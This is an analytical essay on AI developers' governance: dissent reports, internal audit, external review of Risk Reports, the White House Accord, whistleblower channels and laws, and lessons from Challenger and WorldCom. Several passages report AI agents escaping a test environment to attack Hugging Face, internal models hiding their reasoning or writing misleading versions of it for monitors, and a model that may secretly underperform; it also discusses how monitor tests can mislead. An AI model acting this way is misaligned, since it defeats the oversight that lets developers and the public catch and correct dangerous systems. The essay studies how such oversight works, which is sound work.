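However, 23 people in the survey reported evasion or pushback. In one case, staff altered data for an audit and changed it back afterwards. An auditor who looked only at the file on the day of the audit would have found nothing wrong. OpenAI's proposal to keep tamper-proof records of what its agents do in training and testing would make this much harder, though it wouldn't stop anyone from keeping an awkward conversation out of the file.

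The respondents came from an online panel, not a random sample, and even a random sample of that size would give the 58% figure a margin of error of about ten percentage points either way. Most respondents held junior posts, so they may have seen colleagues dodge a form without knowing what senior managers do with it. They also worked in many sectors, and an AI developer with a large safety staff could be better or worse than the average. The survey shows that people evade record-keeping, but it gives little idea of how often this happens at the companies that train the most powerful models.

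### When a document changes a decision

A company can produce an honest, complete file that has no effect on what the company does. To see whether documentation makes a difference, Winecoff and Bogen reviewed 37 proposed formats for documenting AI and 22 studies of how such formats fared, eight of which came from the proposals themselves. They found four ways documentation is supposed to help: telling people downstream what a system is unsuitable for, helping teams work together on risks, making the writer think about ethics, and encouraging better habits in development and oversight.

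The studies also found that companies gave staff too little time and reward for writing documents, and that the documents weren't passed between departments. Some writers missed ethical problems or had no power to act on the ones they recognised. The form was often an extra chore, separate from the tools and routines of the job. Staff make much the same complaints about responsible AI work in general, which suggests that a better template won't fix the problems.

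Whether a document shapes a decision or merely records it depends largely on when it is written. An engineer who has to describe a dataset's gaps before training starts can still find better data. After training, the same description can only be used to warn people about the gaps. Winecoff and Bogen recommend documenting the development process as it happens, partly because nobody can reconstruct it later by inspecting the finished system. Inspecting a model does not reveal, for instance, why its developers rejected a safeguard.

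A report also has to suit its readers. Winecoff and Bogen note that a report for researchers, such as GPT-4's, can exceed 50 pages of dense technical language and be of little use to anyone else, while a document that satisfies a compliance team may not help the people who put a model to use. A company could write separate versions but would have to keep them consistent, and Anthropic's use of both "low" and "very low" shows that even a single document can be inconsistent. Automating the writing would save time but could remove the thinking that is one of the reasons to write.

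The review is a limited guide to system cards and Risk Reports because it covers studies chosen because they seemed informative, rather than all those that met a fixed rule, and largely leaves documents for general-purpose models to future research. Still, its findings favour OpenAI's training guidelines over a report that arrives after the decision, provided that the people who read the dissent are willing to stop a run. One test would be to count the runs the company delayed, changed or cancelled after reading a dissent report. If there are none over several years, the reports are probably kept only as records.

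### Candour and the courts

Candid internal records can also hurt the company that keeps them. In an American civil suit, each side can demand relevant documents from the other. If an employee filed a dissent report warning of a hole in a sandbox, and a model escaped through it a month later, the claimant's lawyer would use the report as key evidence against the company. Lawyers' confidential advice to a company is usually protected from disclosure, but ordinary business records are not, and a company can't protect a fact by telling a lawyer about it.

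Companies can respond in ways that make their records less useful. Staff learn to write "opportunity for improvement" when they mean "this doesn't work", or they phone instead of writing. Managers may copy lawyers into every discussion in the hope of protecting it. For the same reason, Anthropic reserves the right to redact text from outside reviewers' copies if sharing it would endanger its legal right to keep the information confidential, though it expects to do this rarely.

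Publicity can discourage candour even without a lawsuit. Anthropic voluntarily disclosed the contractor gap and got a headline about bioweapon filters, while a rival that had a similar gap but kept quiet, or never looked for one, would have got none. If journalists, customers and regulators punish only the companies that admit mistakes, the next Risk Report will contain fewer admissions.

But having no records can also hurt a company in court. A negligence case usually depends on whether the company took reasonable care, which is hard to show without records. The best evidence is a document raising the hazard, followed by another showing what the company did about it. A clear warning with no reply damages the company's case, and the law is right to make that expensive. OpenAI's requirement that the training team answer each dissent report therefore protects the company as well as the public,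 as long as the answers are substantive.

In some other industries, the law protects candid analysis of accidents and errors from use in lawsuits, but not the underlying facts. American law bars people who sue over a plane crash from using the National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports as evidence, although they can use the facts that investigators gathered. A 2005 American law on patient safety lets hospitals share analyses of their errors with specialist organisations without having to give those analyses to claimants, but it does not protect patients' original medical records.

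A similar rule for AI could keep dissent reports out of damages claims while leaving test results, logs and the names of the people who approved a run available to the court. Claimants would lose what may be the only proof that executives knew of a danger. The protection could lapse if the company told the court that nobody had warned it. The rule should never keep reports from regulators, who need to read the warnings before anyone is hurt.

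## Internal audit and outside review

Candid records protect the public only if someone who didn't write them checks them against what the company actually does. Someone had to inspect the filters to discover that the contractors' exchanges were unfiltered, because another careful reading of Anthropic's February Risk Report wouldn't have revealed it.

### What makes a check credible

Suppose a developer hires a firm to find out whether its monitors catch misbehaving AI agents. The firm should be independent, meaning it didn't design the monitors and doesn't get most of its income from the developer. It needs access to logs and engineers, because the written policy shows only what the monitors are supposed to do. It needs a standard, such as a rule that monitors must cover every agent session, or it can't tell a good result from a bad one. Its findings should go to somebody senior to the manager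 who runs the monitors. The developer should have to fix each fault by a set date or explain why it won't.

Outside review may not help much if it lacks either an adequate scope or a duty for the company to respond. *Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026) describes an evaluator that agrees to a narrow scope and issues a favourable report, which customers then mistake for an endorsement of the whole system. In *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026), Miranda Bogen, who co-wrote the review of AI documentation with Winecoff, says outside testers can't change companies' behaviour by themselves. Bogen also wants measurement standards, ways to tell outsiders about failed checks, and a requirement to fix what testers find, and warns that evaluation could otherwise become a "checkbox exercise".

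A standard is especially hard to write for AI because naming a risk is much easier than measuring it. Researchers have published at least 74 catalogues of AI risks, but Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar (2026), whose firm Eticas sells AI audits, complain in *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* that almost all of them name risks without explaining how to measure them. In their example, the risk is that a model reveals personal data that somebody has entered into it. To grade that risk, an auditor needs a test, a measurement (here, the share of trials in which the model reveals an email address), a scale that converts the measurement into a severity from 0 to 5, and a rule that converts severities into a grade from A to E.

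Eticas applied its scale to published results for a 2023 version of GPT-4. The model revealed the address in 0% of trials under the mildest test, 51% under a harder one and 84% under the hardest. The average is 45%, but Eticas grades on the worst result, so the model got an E. The scale also involves judgement. The worst severity level starts at 60% for data that a user entered but at 30% for data the model memorised in training, because people don't know about the second kind of exposure. Eticas discloses its cut-offs for this example but keeps most of the others private, so a rival auditor couldn't reproduce most of its grades.

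### How internal audit differs from safety work

Internal audit is a unit inside an organisation that checks its controls and reports to the board, not to the managers it checks. Safety staff test whether a model is dangerous, and a compliance team helps managers obey laws and company policies, often by writing procedures and training people. Internal auditors examine whether the organisation can rely on both groups' work.

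If the safety team reports that a model refused 98% of dangerous requests, for example, an auditor would check whether the team tested the released version, whether anyone left out bad results, and whether the executives saw the figure before they approved the release. The auditor might repeat a few tests, but wouldn't take over the team's job. This arrangement eases Thompson's tension between independence and knowledge, because auditors work inside the company but, if the board protects them, their pay and promotion don't depend on the managers they criticise.

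### The proposal for frontier developers

*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, December 2025) sets out the choices a developer would face in creating one. The paper found that outside checks mostly covered narrow technical matters, such as a model's hacking ability, along with standard security certificates. It found little evidence that anyone was checking company-wide governance or whether developers followed their own safety frameworks.

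Their main question is what the auditors should examine. They compare three levels:

| Level | What auditors examine | How quickly findings go out of date | Cost | Disruption to releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Whether tests of dangerous abilities are valid and filters withstand attack | Quickly | High | High |
| System | Access controls, logs, monitoring, protection against theft, response to incidents | Moderately | Medium | Medium |
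| Governance | Who may decide, how warnings reach the board, who can override a safeguard | Slowly | Low | Low |

Gomez and colleagues think that combining all three gives the most durable assurance but has the highest total cost. A company short of money or patience will be tempted to start with the governance audit, which is the cheapest and disrupts releases least. Its auditors would then read committee minutes, but nobody would check the systems the committee was discussing.

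Anthropic's contractor gap was a system-level fault that an auditor could have looked for by sampling. If 1% of all exchanges bypassed the filters, a random sample of 300 would have about a 95% chance of including at least one that did (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). If only 0.1% bypassed them, the chance would fall to about 26%. A careful auditor would therefore sample each source of traffic separately. If none of the contractors' exchanges passed through the filters, checking a single one would reveal the problem. The auditor would first have to know that this traffic existed, which is why audit plans usually start with an inventory of what there is to check.

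The company must also decide who does the auditing. Its own employees can see secrets with less risk of a leak, but an outside firm looks more independent. Gomez and colleagues lean towards a mixture, with a chief audit executive inside the company who brings in specialists and controls how much each sees.

How often to audit depends on the level being audited. According to the cited figures, a major model comes out roughly every 110 days, so about three would be released between annual audits. That gap might be acceptable for the board's procedures, but not for a filter that attackers are learning to defeat. More frequent audits take more of the safety staff's time, and few people can audit a model's behaviour.

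The most awkward choice is how much access to give auditors. They will learn little from policies and organisation charts alone. Letting them read code and logs would tell them far more, but it would also give a thief more accounts to attack. The proposal includes tiers of access, secure rooms and permissions that expire, which would reduce this risk but not remove it.

The proposal compares designs on paper and doesn't report a trial at an AI developer. It acknowledges an earlier warning from the governance researcher Jonas Schuett that real independence is hard to preserve in a fast-moving, founder-led company. A reporting line to the board gives auditors little protection if the board won't stand up to the chief executive.

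### Which developers have internal audit

Outsiders can't easily tell which developers have the function that Gomez and colleagues describe. Meta and Google's parent company, Alphabet, have internal auditors, as large listed companies generally do. Internal auditors traditionally focus on accounts, computer security and legal compliance, so having them doesn't show that anyone audits the companies' AI safety frameworks.

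Anthropic promises regular internal reviews of how it carries out its safety policy, but doesn't specify who conducts them or whether the reviewers report to the board. OpenAI's training guidelines provide for auditors to see safety cases, which is narrower than auditing the company. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI may encourage more developers to adopt internal audit. Companies that sign it must make someone responsible for assessing their risk controls and reporting the results to the board, though they can choose who that is.

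### Anthropic's external review

Anthropic has the more detailed rules for outside review. It requires a full external review only when a Risk Report is significantly redacted and covers a model past the threshold for automating AI research. The company decides whether a model has crossed that threshold. A report counts as significantly redacted if any one of the chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board or the Long-Term Benefit Trust judges that it is. The Trust can also request a review when these conditions aren't met, but that review may be private.

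Reviewers need expertise in testing for dangerous abilities, including how such tests can mislead. They also need incentives to be candid. The policy rules out, for instance, a team whose revenue, reputation and success "depend entirely" on continued work for Anthropic and similar companies. Read literally, that example would not exclude a firm that gets 90% of its revenue from AI developers, although the Trust could refuse to approve it.

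The rules on conflicts of interest are stricter. A reviewing organisation can't have a financial interest in Anthropic, and neither can the individual reviewers or anyone above them in the organisation. None of these people can be a relative, romantic partner or housemate of anyone at Anthropic. These rules are sensible, but they don't cover fees, and a reviewer with no shares in the company might still hope for more work from it.

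Anthropic sends the report to reviewers within a week of giving it to the board and the Trust, and asks them for public comments within 30 days. The comments could arrive 37 days after the board got the report, when the company may already have acted on it. Anthropic wants to move towards finishing outside reviews before the board and the Trust do theirs, and may require this later.

Anthropic can divide a report among several reviewers, provided that each section has at least one reviewer. The reviewers assess whether the report contains enough information and whether its reasoning is sound, and they say where they disagree and what would reduce the risk. They can publish anything that isn't confidential, including complaints about how Anthropic behaved during the review. If their disagreement rests on a redacted passage, they can say so without revealing the passage.

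Anthropic's policy has two weaknesses. It doesn't require the company to answer reviewers' recommendations, whereas OpenAI's guidelines require a training team to answer a dissent report. Reviewers get the report and some answers to questions, but the policy doesn't guarantee them access to the models, logs or staff. They can find a bad argument in the report, but would have trouble finding a false statement that everyone at the company believes.

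### The procedural compliance review

About once a year, Anthropic commissions a third party to assess whether it kept the main procedural commitments in its policy. Under its terms, the review focuses on "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". The policy's conflict-of-interest rules for external reviewers don't cover this review, and the policy doesn't commit Anthropic to publishing the result.

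A company could pass the procedural review with a bad Risk Report. Suppose the report rates the danger of sabotage by a model as low because the company's monitors caught 95% of simulated attacks. The procedural reviewer finds nothing wrong, since experts drafted the report, colleagues commented on it, both executives approved it, the board and the Trust received it, and the company published it on time with every redaction disclosed. An external reviewer then reads the private version and notices that the people who built the monitors also wrote all the simulated attacks. The external reviewer rejects the "low" rating because the 95% shows only that the monitors catch attacks their builders thought of, which gives the board little evidence about a model that tries something else.

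Procedural reviews can still catch faults that matter. When Anthropic checked its own compliance in 2024, it found incomplete tests that could have made a model look safer than it was.

The policy doesn't mention a completed review of either kind. METR's review of one section of the February Risk Report was narrower than the full process.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments by Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) explains that "super intelligence" here means AI in general. The companies agreed to monitor risks, set up internal controls, bring in outside auditors or evaluators, and have an independent board committee oversee the findings and the response.

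The accord had no dates until the companies met the administration's AI task force on 3 December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the deadlines they accepted. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. It will also "aim" to have the board committee meet by then to review compliance. There is no deadline for the auditors to finish any work.

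The controls are supposed to ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. This is a reasonable place to start after the attack on Hugging Face. But the standards are internal, so each company could write an easy one and honestly pass. The internal team also isn't necessarily an audit unit. If it has to handle the risks it finds, it can't independently judge how well it handled them.

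Each company hires its own auditor, and presumably selects and pays it too. The published deadlines include no rules on selection or fees. Desai objects that the accord doesn't define who qualifies as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest, so two developers could meet the same commitment with assessments of very different quality. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) adds that rules would stop careless auditors from undercutting careful ones. Both are opinion pieces from the auditing business, and Desai's firm, Schellman, sells accredited assessments and would probably gain from a rule that favoured accreditation. They are still right that rules for auditors are missing.

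There is good evidence from another field that how auditors are paid matters. In Gujarat, India, factories used to choose and pay the firms that audited their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), by Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, reports an experiment that randomly assigned auditors to some factories, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and remeasured some of their readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report a false pass, and the factories they audited cut their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the effect came from payment alone. Chimney emissions are also easier to remeasure than a model's intentions. Even so, the accord seems to leave AI developers with roughly the arrangement that worked badly in Gujarat.

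An industry body could assign the auditors instead. Rubio-Licht cites a CNN report that leaders at Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing a body to test advanced models before release. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind came up with the idea and modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, the American brokers' self-regulator. Elon Musk proposed that rival developers test each other's models. Rivals have the skills, but they would gain from delaying a competitor's launch, and each would have to risk exposing its secrets to the other.

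### Whether audits become ritual

The British accounting scholar Michael Power gave the best-known argument against relying on audits in *The Audit Society* (1997). He described how auditing spread in Britain from company accounts to hospitals, universities and much of the public sector. When an audit failed to prevent a scandal, the usual response was to add more auditing. Auditors couldn't inspect all of these organisations' work themselves, so they increasingly inspected each organisation's systems for controlling it. Organisations responded by producing what auditors could check, such as written objectives, procedures and signatures. The audits reassured people without showing whether patients or students were better off.

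This is close to what Meyer and Rowan meant by ceremonial inspection, and it fits Anthropic's procedural review uncomfortably well. It could also describe the accord in a year, if the auditors confirm only that every company has a team, a set of standards and a committee that has met.

But audits have also caught serious failures. In 2002 Cynthia Cooper, who led internal audit at the American telecoms company WorldCom, and a small team found that the company had disguised about $3.8 billion of ordinary expenses as investments. The finance chief asked Cooper to postpone the work, but she went to the board's audit committee, and the fraud became public within weeks. The outside auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved the accounts. The case supports giving internal auditors a route to the board, and shows that an outside firm is not always tougher.

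The economist Benjamin Olken tested audits in *Monitoring Corruption* (2007), an experiment on road building in more than 600 Indonesian villages. Raising the chance of a government audit from 4% to certainty reduced missing spending by eight percentage points. To measure this, engineers dug samples from the finished roads and estimated what the materials should have cost.

In both cases somebody could compare the paperwork with a ledger or a road. Power's criticism applies most strongly where no such comparison is possible, as with a claim that the risk of catastrophe is "low". Much of an AI developer's safety work does allow such a comparison. An auditor can find out whether exchanges passed through a filter, whether the tested model was the released one, and whether monitors covered every training run. In 2026, outside evaluators with access to OpenAI's internal systems found gaps in its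 monitoring, and the company now monitors every reinforcement learning run and evaluation of its most capable models.

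## How staff object, and what happens to them

A company's staff work with its systems every day and are often the first to notice a fault, while outside evaluators see the systems for a few weeks. A warning from staff helps only if it reaches somebody who can act on it, and people will stop giving warnings if they lose their jobs for it.

### The route of an objection

An engineer who discovers that the monitors were off during a training run would normally tell a manager, who can fix the problem, pass it on or do nothing. If nothing happens, the engineer can file a formal report with a compliance team or a designated executive, who can close it as too vague or as a difference of opinion. If the report stays open, an investigator collects documents and interviews people, but somebody more senior usually decides what to do about the findings. The board may never find out unless a rule requires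 someone to tell it.

A company generally can't lawfully stop an engineer from going to a regulator, though the regulator may lack the power or staff to respond. If the engineer goes to the press, the company can't withdraw the story, but it can dismiss the engineer and sometimes sue.

Figures from finance suggest that the early, internal steps are less safe than this makes them look. *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025), by AIWI, a non-profit that supports AI whistleblowers, cites data from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). About 75% of successful whistleblowers had reported internally first, as had 95% of the people in documented retaliation cases. These are different groups, so the figures can't be used to calculate how reporting internally affects the risk of retaliation. Internal reporters probably do face more of it, because a company can't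 punish someone for a report it doesn't know about.

### Anthropic's channel

Anthropic promises its staff a way to report suspected breaches of its safety policy, anonymously or by name. Staff can choose who receives the report, and the options include the Responsible Scaling Officer and at least one executive who doesn't report to that officer. The company must investigate promptly, correct any breach it confirms, and document the report and the findings. The board gets a quarterly update on all reports, including those the company could not substantiate. If a substantiated report involves a material safety risk, the company must tell the board promptly and may choose to tell the public.

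The quarterly update is the best part of this procedure because an executive who wants to suppress a report must also leave it out of the update, which is more serious than failing to reply to an email. But executives or their staff presumably write the update, so the board can learn that somebody complained about a test without learning how good the complaint was.

The channel covers only breaches of the safety policy. As AIWI noted, Anthropic handles other misconduct under policies it had not published. A researcher who thinks the company is following the safety policy, but that the policy allows too much risk, has no breach to report.

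### OpenAI's channel

OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), revised in January, sets out separate procedures for misconduct and "AI Safety Concerns". Staff can report misconduct to a manager, Compliance, the legal department, human resources or an anonymous line, among others. OpenAI aims to acknowledge the report within two business days. It then checks for conflicts of interest, assigns an investigator, and updates the reporter within 30 days unless something exceptional prevents it. The investigator takes the findings to "the appropriate manager" to agree on the outcome and any discipline. In retaliation cases, the company may check on the reporter 30 to 45 days after the investigation closes.

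OpenAI's policy gives AI safety concerns a less formal process. It encourages staff to raise them in ordinary meetings, but staff can also take them to Compliance or use the anonymous line. Compliance consults experts and checks whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. It can send the concern to senior leadership, the Safety Advisory Group or the board's safety committee, or it can end the review by concluding that the matter is a business or policy decision already in the proper hands. OpenAI states that this review is not a formal investigation, and the policy sets no deadlines for it.

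The same incident can fall under either procedure. An intentional violation of OpenAI's AI safety policies is misconduct, while "noncompliance with the Preparedness Framework" is listed as a safety concern. An engineer who sees a skipped test may not know whether anyone skipped it on purpose, yet intent affects whether an investigator looks into it.

There is a reasonable case for the lighter process, because most safety disputes are about judgement, and an investigator who treated each one as possible wrongdoing would make colleagues defensive. OpenAI's channel is also broader than Anthropic's, because it accepts concerns about risks that break no rule. In *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), AIWI called the new policy the most comprehensive published by a frontier AI company, but found no way to appeal and no regular reports to the board about how staff use the system.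 AIWI also warned that American employers usually keep the right to dismiss people at will, so a promise not to retaliate may not be enforceable beyond what the law already requires.

Other developers had published less. When the Future of Life Institute asked companies about their whistleblowing policies, xAI said it had one but kept it private (*Indicator Whistleblowing policies*, 2025).

### Promises not to criticise the company

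A non-disparagement clause forbids someone to criticise the company, and it can still apply after they leave. In 2024 OpenAI staff complained that the company had asked people to sign such agreements and had tied the agreements to their shares, according to The Financial Gazette's *OpenAI employees want protections to speak out on ‘serious risks’ of AI*. Someone who gave a critical interview could lose equity they had earned over years of work. OpenAI released former employees from the agreements. One of them, Jacob Hilton, gave the company credit but warned that staff might still fear being "fired and sued for damages".

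Whistleblowers also complained to the SEC that July. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Whistleblowers*, they alleged that OpenAI's contracts could have penalised staff for raising concerns with federal regulators and made them waive their right to whistleblower rewards. OpenAI first published its policy on raising concerns three months later.

Anthropic's safety policy now rules out non-disparagement terms that could discourage current or former employees from publicly raising safety concerns. Agreements can still include a non-disparagement clause, but it can't stop the person from raising safety concerns or disclosing that the clause exists. Disclosure matters because a secret clause is hard for anyone else to challenge. The duty of confidentiality still applies, so a former employee may be free to call a safety test inadequate but not to describe it.

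### What the law protects

California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced AI models, includes protections for whistleblowers. The main ones cover employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, the serious events that developers must report to the state. They clearly cover a safety tester but may not cover an engineer on a product team.

To be protected, the employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the developer has broken the law or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. It protects disclosures to the state attorney general, federal authorities, the employee's superiors, and colleagues with authority to investigate or correct the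 problem. It doesn't list journalists or outside evaluators.

Large developers must also run an anonymous reporting channel, send monthly updates to anyone who makes a report, and share reports with officers and directors every quarter. AIWI found that OpenAI's policy left out the monthly and quarterly duties. The company must still meet them, but staff who read only the policy wouldn't know about them.

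| Law | Who is covered | Protected disclosures | Remedies |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Staff responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents | Catastrophic danger or breaches of SB 53, reported inside the company or to government | Court orders against the developer; legal fees |
| US, Sarbanes-Oxley Act | Employees of listed companies and their contractors | Fraud on shareholders and related offences, reported internally or to government | Reinstatement, back pay and other losses |
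| US, Dodd-Frank Act | People who report to the SEC | Possible breaches of securities law | Reinstatement, double back pay; a share of large fines |
| EU, Whistleblower Directive | Staff, contractors, applicants and others | Breaches of listed EU laws, including the AI Act since August 2026 | Set by each country; the employer must justify the harm |

The federal laws were written for fraud, so they protect a warning about dangerous AI only indirectly. If a listed company told investors that its monitors covered every training run, an employee who knew otherwise could report a misleading statement to shareholders, but one who only thought the model was too dangerous to train would have no such claim. AIWI also points to the Supreme Court's decision in *Digital Realty v. Somers* (2018), which limits Dodd-Frank's protection against retaliation to people who have reported to the SEC and so excludes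 employees who report only internally.

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in 2025 to close this gap. It would cover failures to respond to a substantial and specific danger from AI, even if nobody had broken a law, and would protect internal reports. According to AIWI, Congress had not passed it as of January 2026.

European law goes further in protecting people who go to the press. It can protect them if earlier reports got no proper response in time, if the danger to the public is imminent or obvious, or if the authority is likely to expose them to retaliation or let evidence disappear. OpenAI reproduces these conditions in an appendix for EU countries where it has at least 50 employees, but they would give little protection to a researcher in San Francisco.

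### How warnings failed before Challenger

Protection for objectors is of limited use if an organisation has learned to treat warning signs as normal. *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), by the sociologist Diane Vaughan, describes how this happened at NASA. The space shuttle Challenger broke up 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in a booster rocket that rubber rings were supposed to seal.

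The designers assumed that the gas would never damage the rings, but engineers found damage after the shuttle's second flight, in 1981. They took it seriously, ran tests, and calculated that a ring could lose much more material and still seal, and there was a second ring as a backup. They formally accepted the risk, and the shuttle flew again. Later flights came back with damage inside the tested margin, which seemed to confirm the analysis. When the damage got worse, they repeated the process and accepted more. Vaughan called this the "normalization of deviance". At each step, people compared the new damage with what they had last accepted, not with the original expectation of none.

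In Vaughan's account, managers mostly followed the rules, and doing so left a record of approved decisions. Vaughan rejected the popular explanation that they knowingly risked lives to keep to the schedule. Money and deadlines mattered because they had shaped what everyone considered reasonable.

The division of work hid the problem from the people at the top. Engineers who knew the joint wrote detailed reports, each level of management summarised them for the next, and in the summaries that reached the top, the rings were one accepted risk among many. Vaughan called this "structural secrecy", because the organisation's structure concealed information even when nobody meant to hide it. The night before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, advised against flying below 53°F (12°C), the temperature of the coldest earlier launch. NASA managers challenged their evidence,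 which was incomplete. Thiokol's managers then conferred privately and overruled their engineers. Nobody told the most senior launch officials about the dispute.

California sued OpenAI in November 2026 over the attack on Hugging Face. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the company "ignored or missed signs" that its agents had escaped their test environment. Vaughan's work suggests a third possibility, that people saw the signs and found an innocent explanation for them. OpenAI's engineers had noticed some of the agents' unauthorised traffic in May, but the public evidence doesn't show how they interpreted it.

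Staff could also come to accept a little less visibility with each new model. OpenAI released Astra even though the company would probably not reliably catch the model secretly underperforming on purpose. If staff compare the next model's working notes with Astra's, a further small loss of visibility may look acceptable. Comparing every model with a limit set before Astra would show the whole decline.

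But NASA's engineers had a clear expectation of how the O-rings should perform, and they could recover the boosters and measure the rings. AI developers often have no agreed description of normal behaviour, and a new model may fail in a way its predecessor couldn't. NASA's managers also believed the launch was acceptably safe, whereas several AI executives say publicly that their technology could be catastrophic. Ignorance at the top therefore explains AI companies' conduct less fully than it explains NASA's.

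A whistleblower line would probably not have saved Challenger, because the engineers had already objected openly. They needed a rule that their objection be passed on to everyone who had to approve the launch. Anthropic has something close to such a rule, since critical comments on a Risk Report go to the board. OpenAI's safety review also usefully covers whether the right decision-makers have enough information, which Challenger's did not have on the night before the launch.

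Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, refused to sign the recommendation to launch Challenger. Thiokol demoted him after he testified to the presidential commission, then reversed the demotion under pressure from Congress and put him in charge of redesigning the booster joint.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni around the end of September 2026. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR, the outside evaluator. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, reports that OpenAI accused them of mishandling sensitive information outside its procedures and of a pattern of misconduct, but gave no specifics. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over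 AI risks* (2026), OpenAI later described a "breach of trust" and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

The three dispute this. Korbak says the company told him verbally, not in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. He replied in public, "Talking to METR was my job." Wang says the stated reason was access to an executive's email. In their joint letter, Korbak and colleagues say that Wang was given the access for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove it, but the department failed to do so. Wang opened a sensitive message by accident and told the executive within minutes. Balesni had been negotiating with other companies about keeping models' reasoning open to monitoring. The letter says that senior people supported this work and that sensitive details were removed before he shared anything. Balesni believes that OpenAI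 dismissed the three for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests.

They also deny leaking to The Information, which had published a story about a less monitorable design. They mention rumours about a board-level memo and say nobody at OpenAI ever put that accusation to them. They sent the letter to the board's safety committee, the Safety Advisory Group and another advisory council, and asked OpenAI to write down how staff may work with outside safety organisations. Twenty House Democrats later asked Sam Altman to protect the company's whistleblowers (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*).

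OpenAI handled this badly by the standards of administrative law, even if its accusations are true. The researchers say they got no written reasons and no chance to answer at least one of the charges. American employers seldom have to give staff either, but a company that depends on its researchers to report dangers has its own reasons to provide both.

### People who leave, and people who talk anonymously

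Other staff left by choice. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #81* (2026). Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's alignment science lead, judged current models low-risk but personally put the chance of extinction within a decade at more than 10%. The two seem to disagree less about the danger than about whether a responsible person can keep working at Anthropic. David Robinson, who complained about rushed launches when resigning from OpenAI, also called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026). OpenAI replied that it slows down when necessary.

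Resigning means giving up a job, so it is a credible sign of sincere concern, though not proof that the concern is right. It also removes a critic from the organisation. The economist Albert Hirschman argued in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) that an organisation can get worse when the people who care most about its quality leave first, because those who stay complain less.

Others stayed and talked to a reporter. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 24 November 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside the two companies. They said many employees no longer believed the most powerful internal models could be released safely. Some wanted to keep such models inside the companies, and some wanted to stop training new ones. Researchers described internal models that hide their reasoning or write a misleading version of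 it for the monitors. Several employees thought executives no longer understood how severe the risks were.

OpenAI's spokesperson pointed to new safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic's spokesperson replied that "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company had delayed training a recent model to improve security. Anthropic's point about internal models is a good one, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face were running on unreleased models.

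Anonymous sources can't show how common these doubts are, and people who seek out a journalist may be unusually worried. Still, given the number of sources, it's unlikely that Mills found only a few disgruntled staff. Their decision to go to a journalist is also consistent with the gaps in the formal channels. Doubting whether anyone should train the next model isn't a breach of Anthropic's policy, and at OpenAI, Compliance could class the question as a business decision that the right people are already making.

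### What secrecy protects, and what it costs

AI developers have good reasons to restrict information. A rival could copy a training method, a foreign government could steal a model, and a description of an unpatched flaw in the monitors could help someone evade them. Some insiders are also a threat. Law360's *Ex-OpenAI Engineer Charged With Bugging Conference Room* describes federal charges that a former engineer hid a recorder in a room where executives met.

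Leaks can hurt safety work too. Korbak and colleagues complain that the story in The Information undermined their efforts to get companies to agree to limits on models that nobody can monitor. Rival companies are unlikely to discuss such limits frankly if they expect to read about the talks in the press.

The risk of dissenting depends heavily on how clear the rules are. OpenAI's policy lists unauthorised disclosure to third parties as misconduct, but a researcher working with an outside evaluator shares information with a third party every day. If nobody has written down what the job authorises, careful people will share less than they are allowed to, and the evaluator will learn less. A written scope for each project, naming the recipients and the types of document they may see, would protect both the secrets and the researcher. The company would lose some flexibility, especially in an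 emergency such as the Hugging Face investigation, when staff were writing the rules as they worked. It could handle those cases by having someone decide on doubtful disclosures within a few hours and record the decision.

### Telling a leak from an objection

A dismissal can have both causes. A company might find a real breach of confidentiality only because it searched the files of someone who had annoyed an executive. SB 53 divides the burden of proof in such cases. The employee must show that a protected disclosure probably contributed to the dismissal. The developer must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed the person anyway for legitimate, independent reasons. In Korbak's case, safety warnings to superiors could count as protected disclosures, but conversations with METR alone might not, because METR is neither a public authority nor part of OpenAI.

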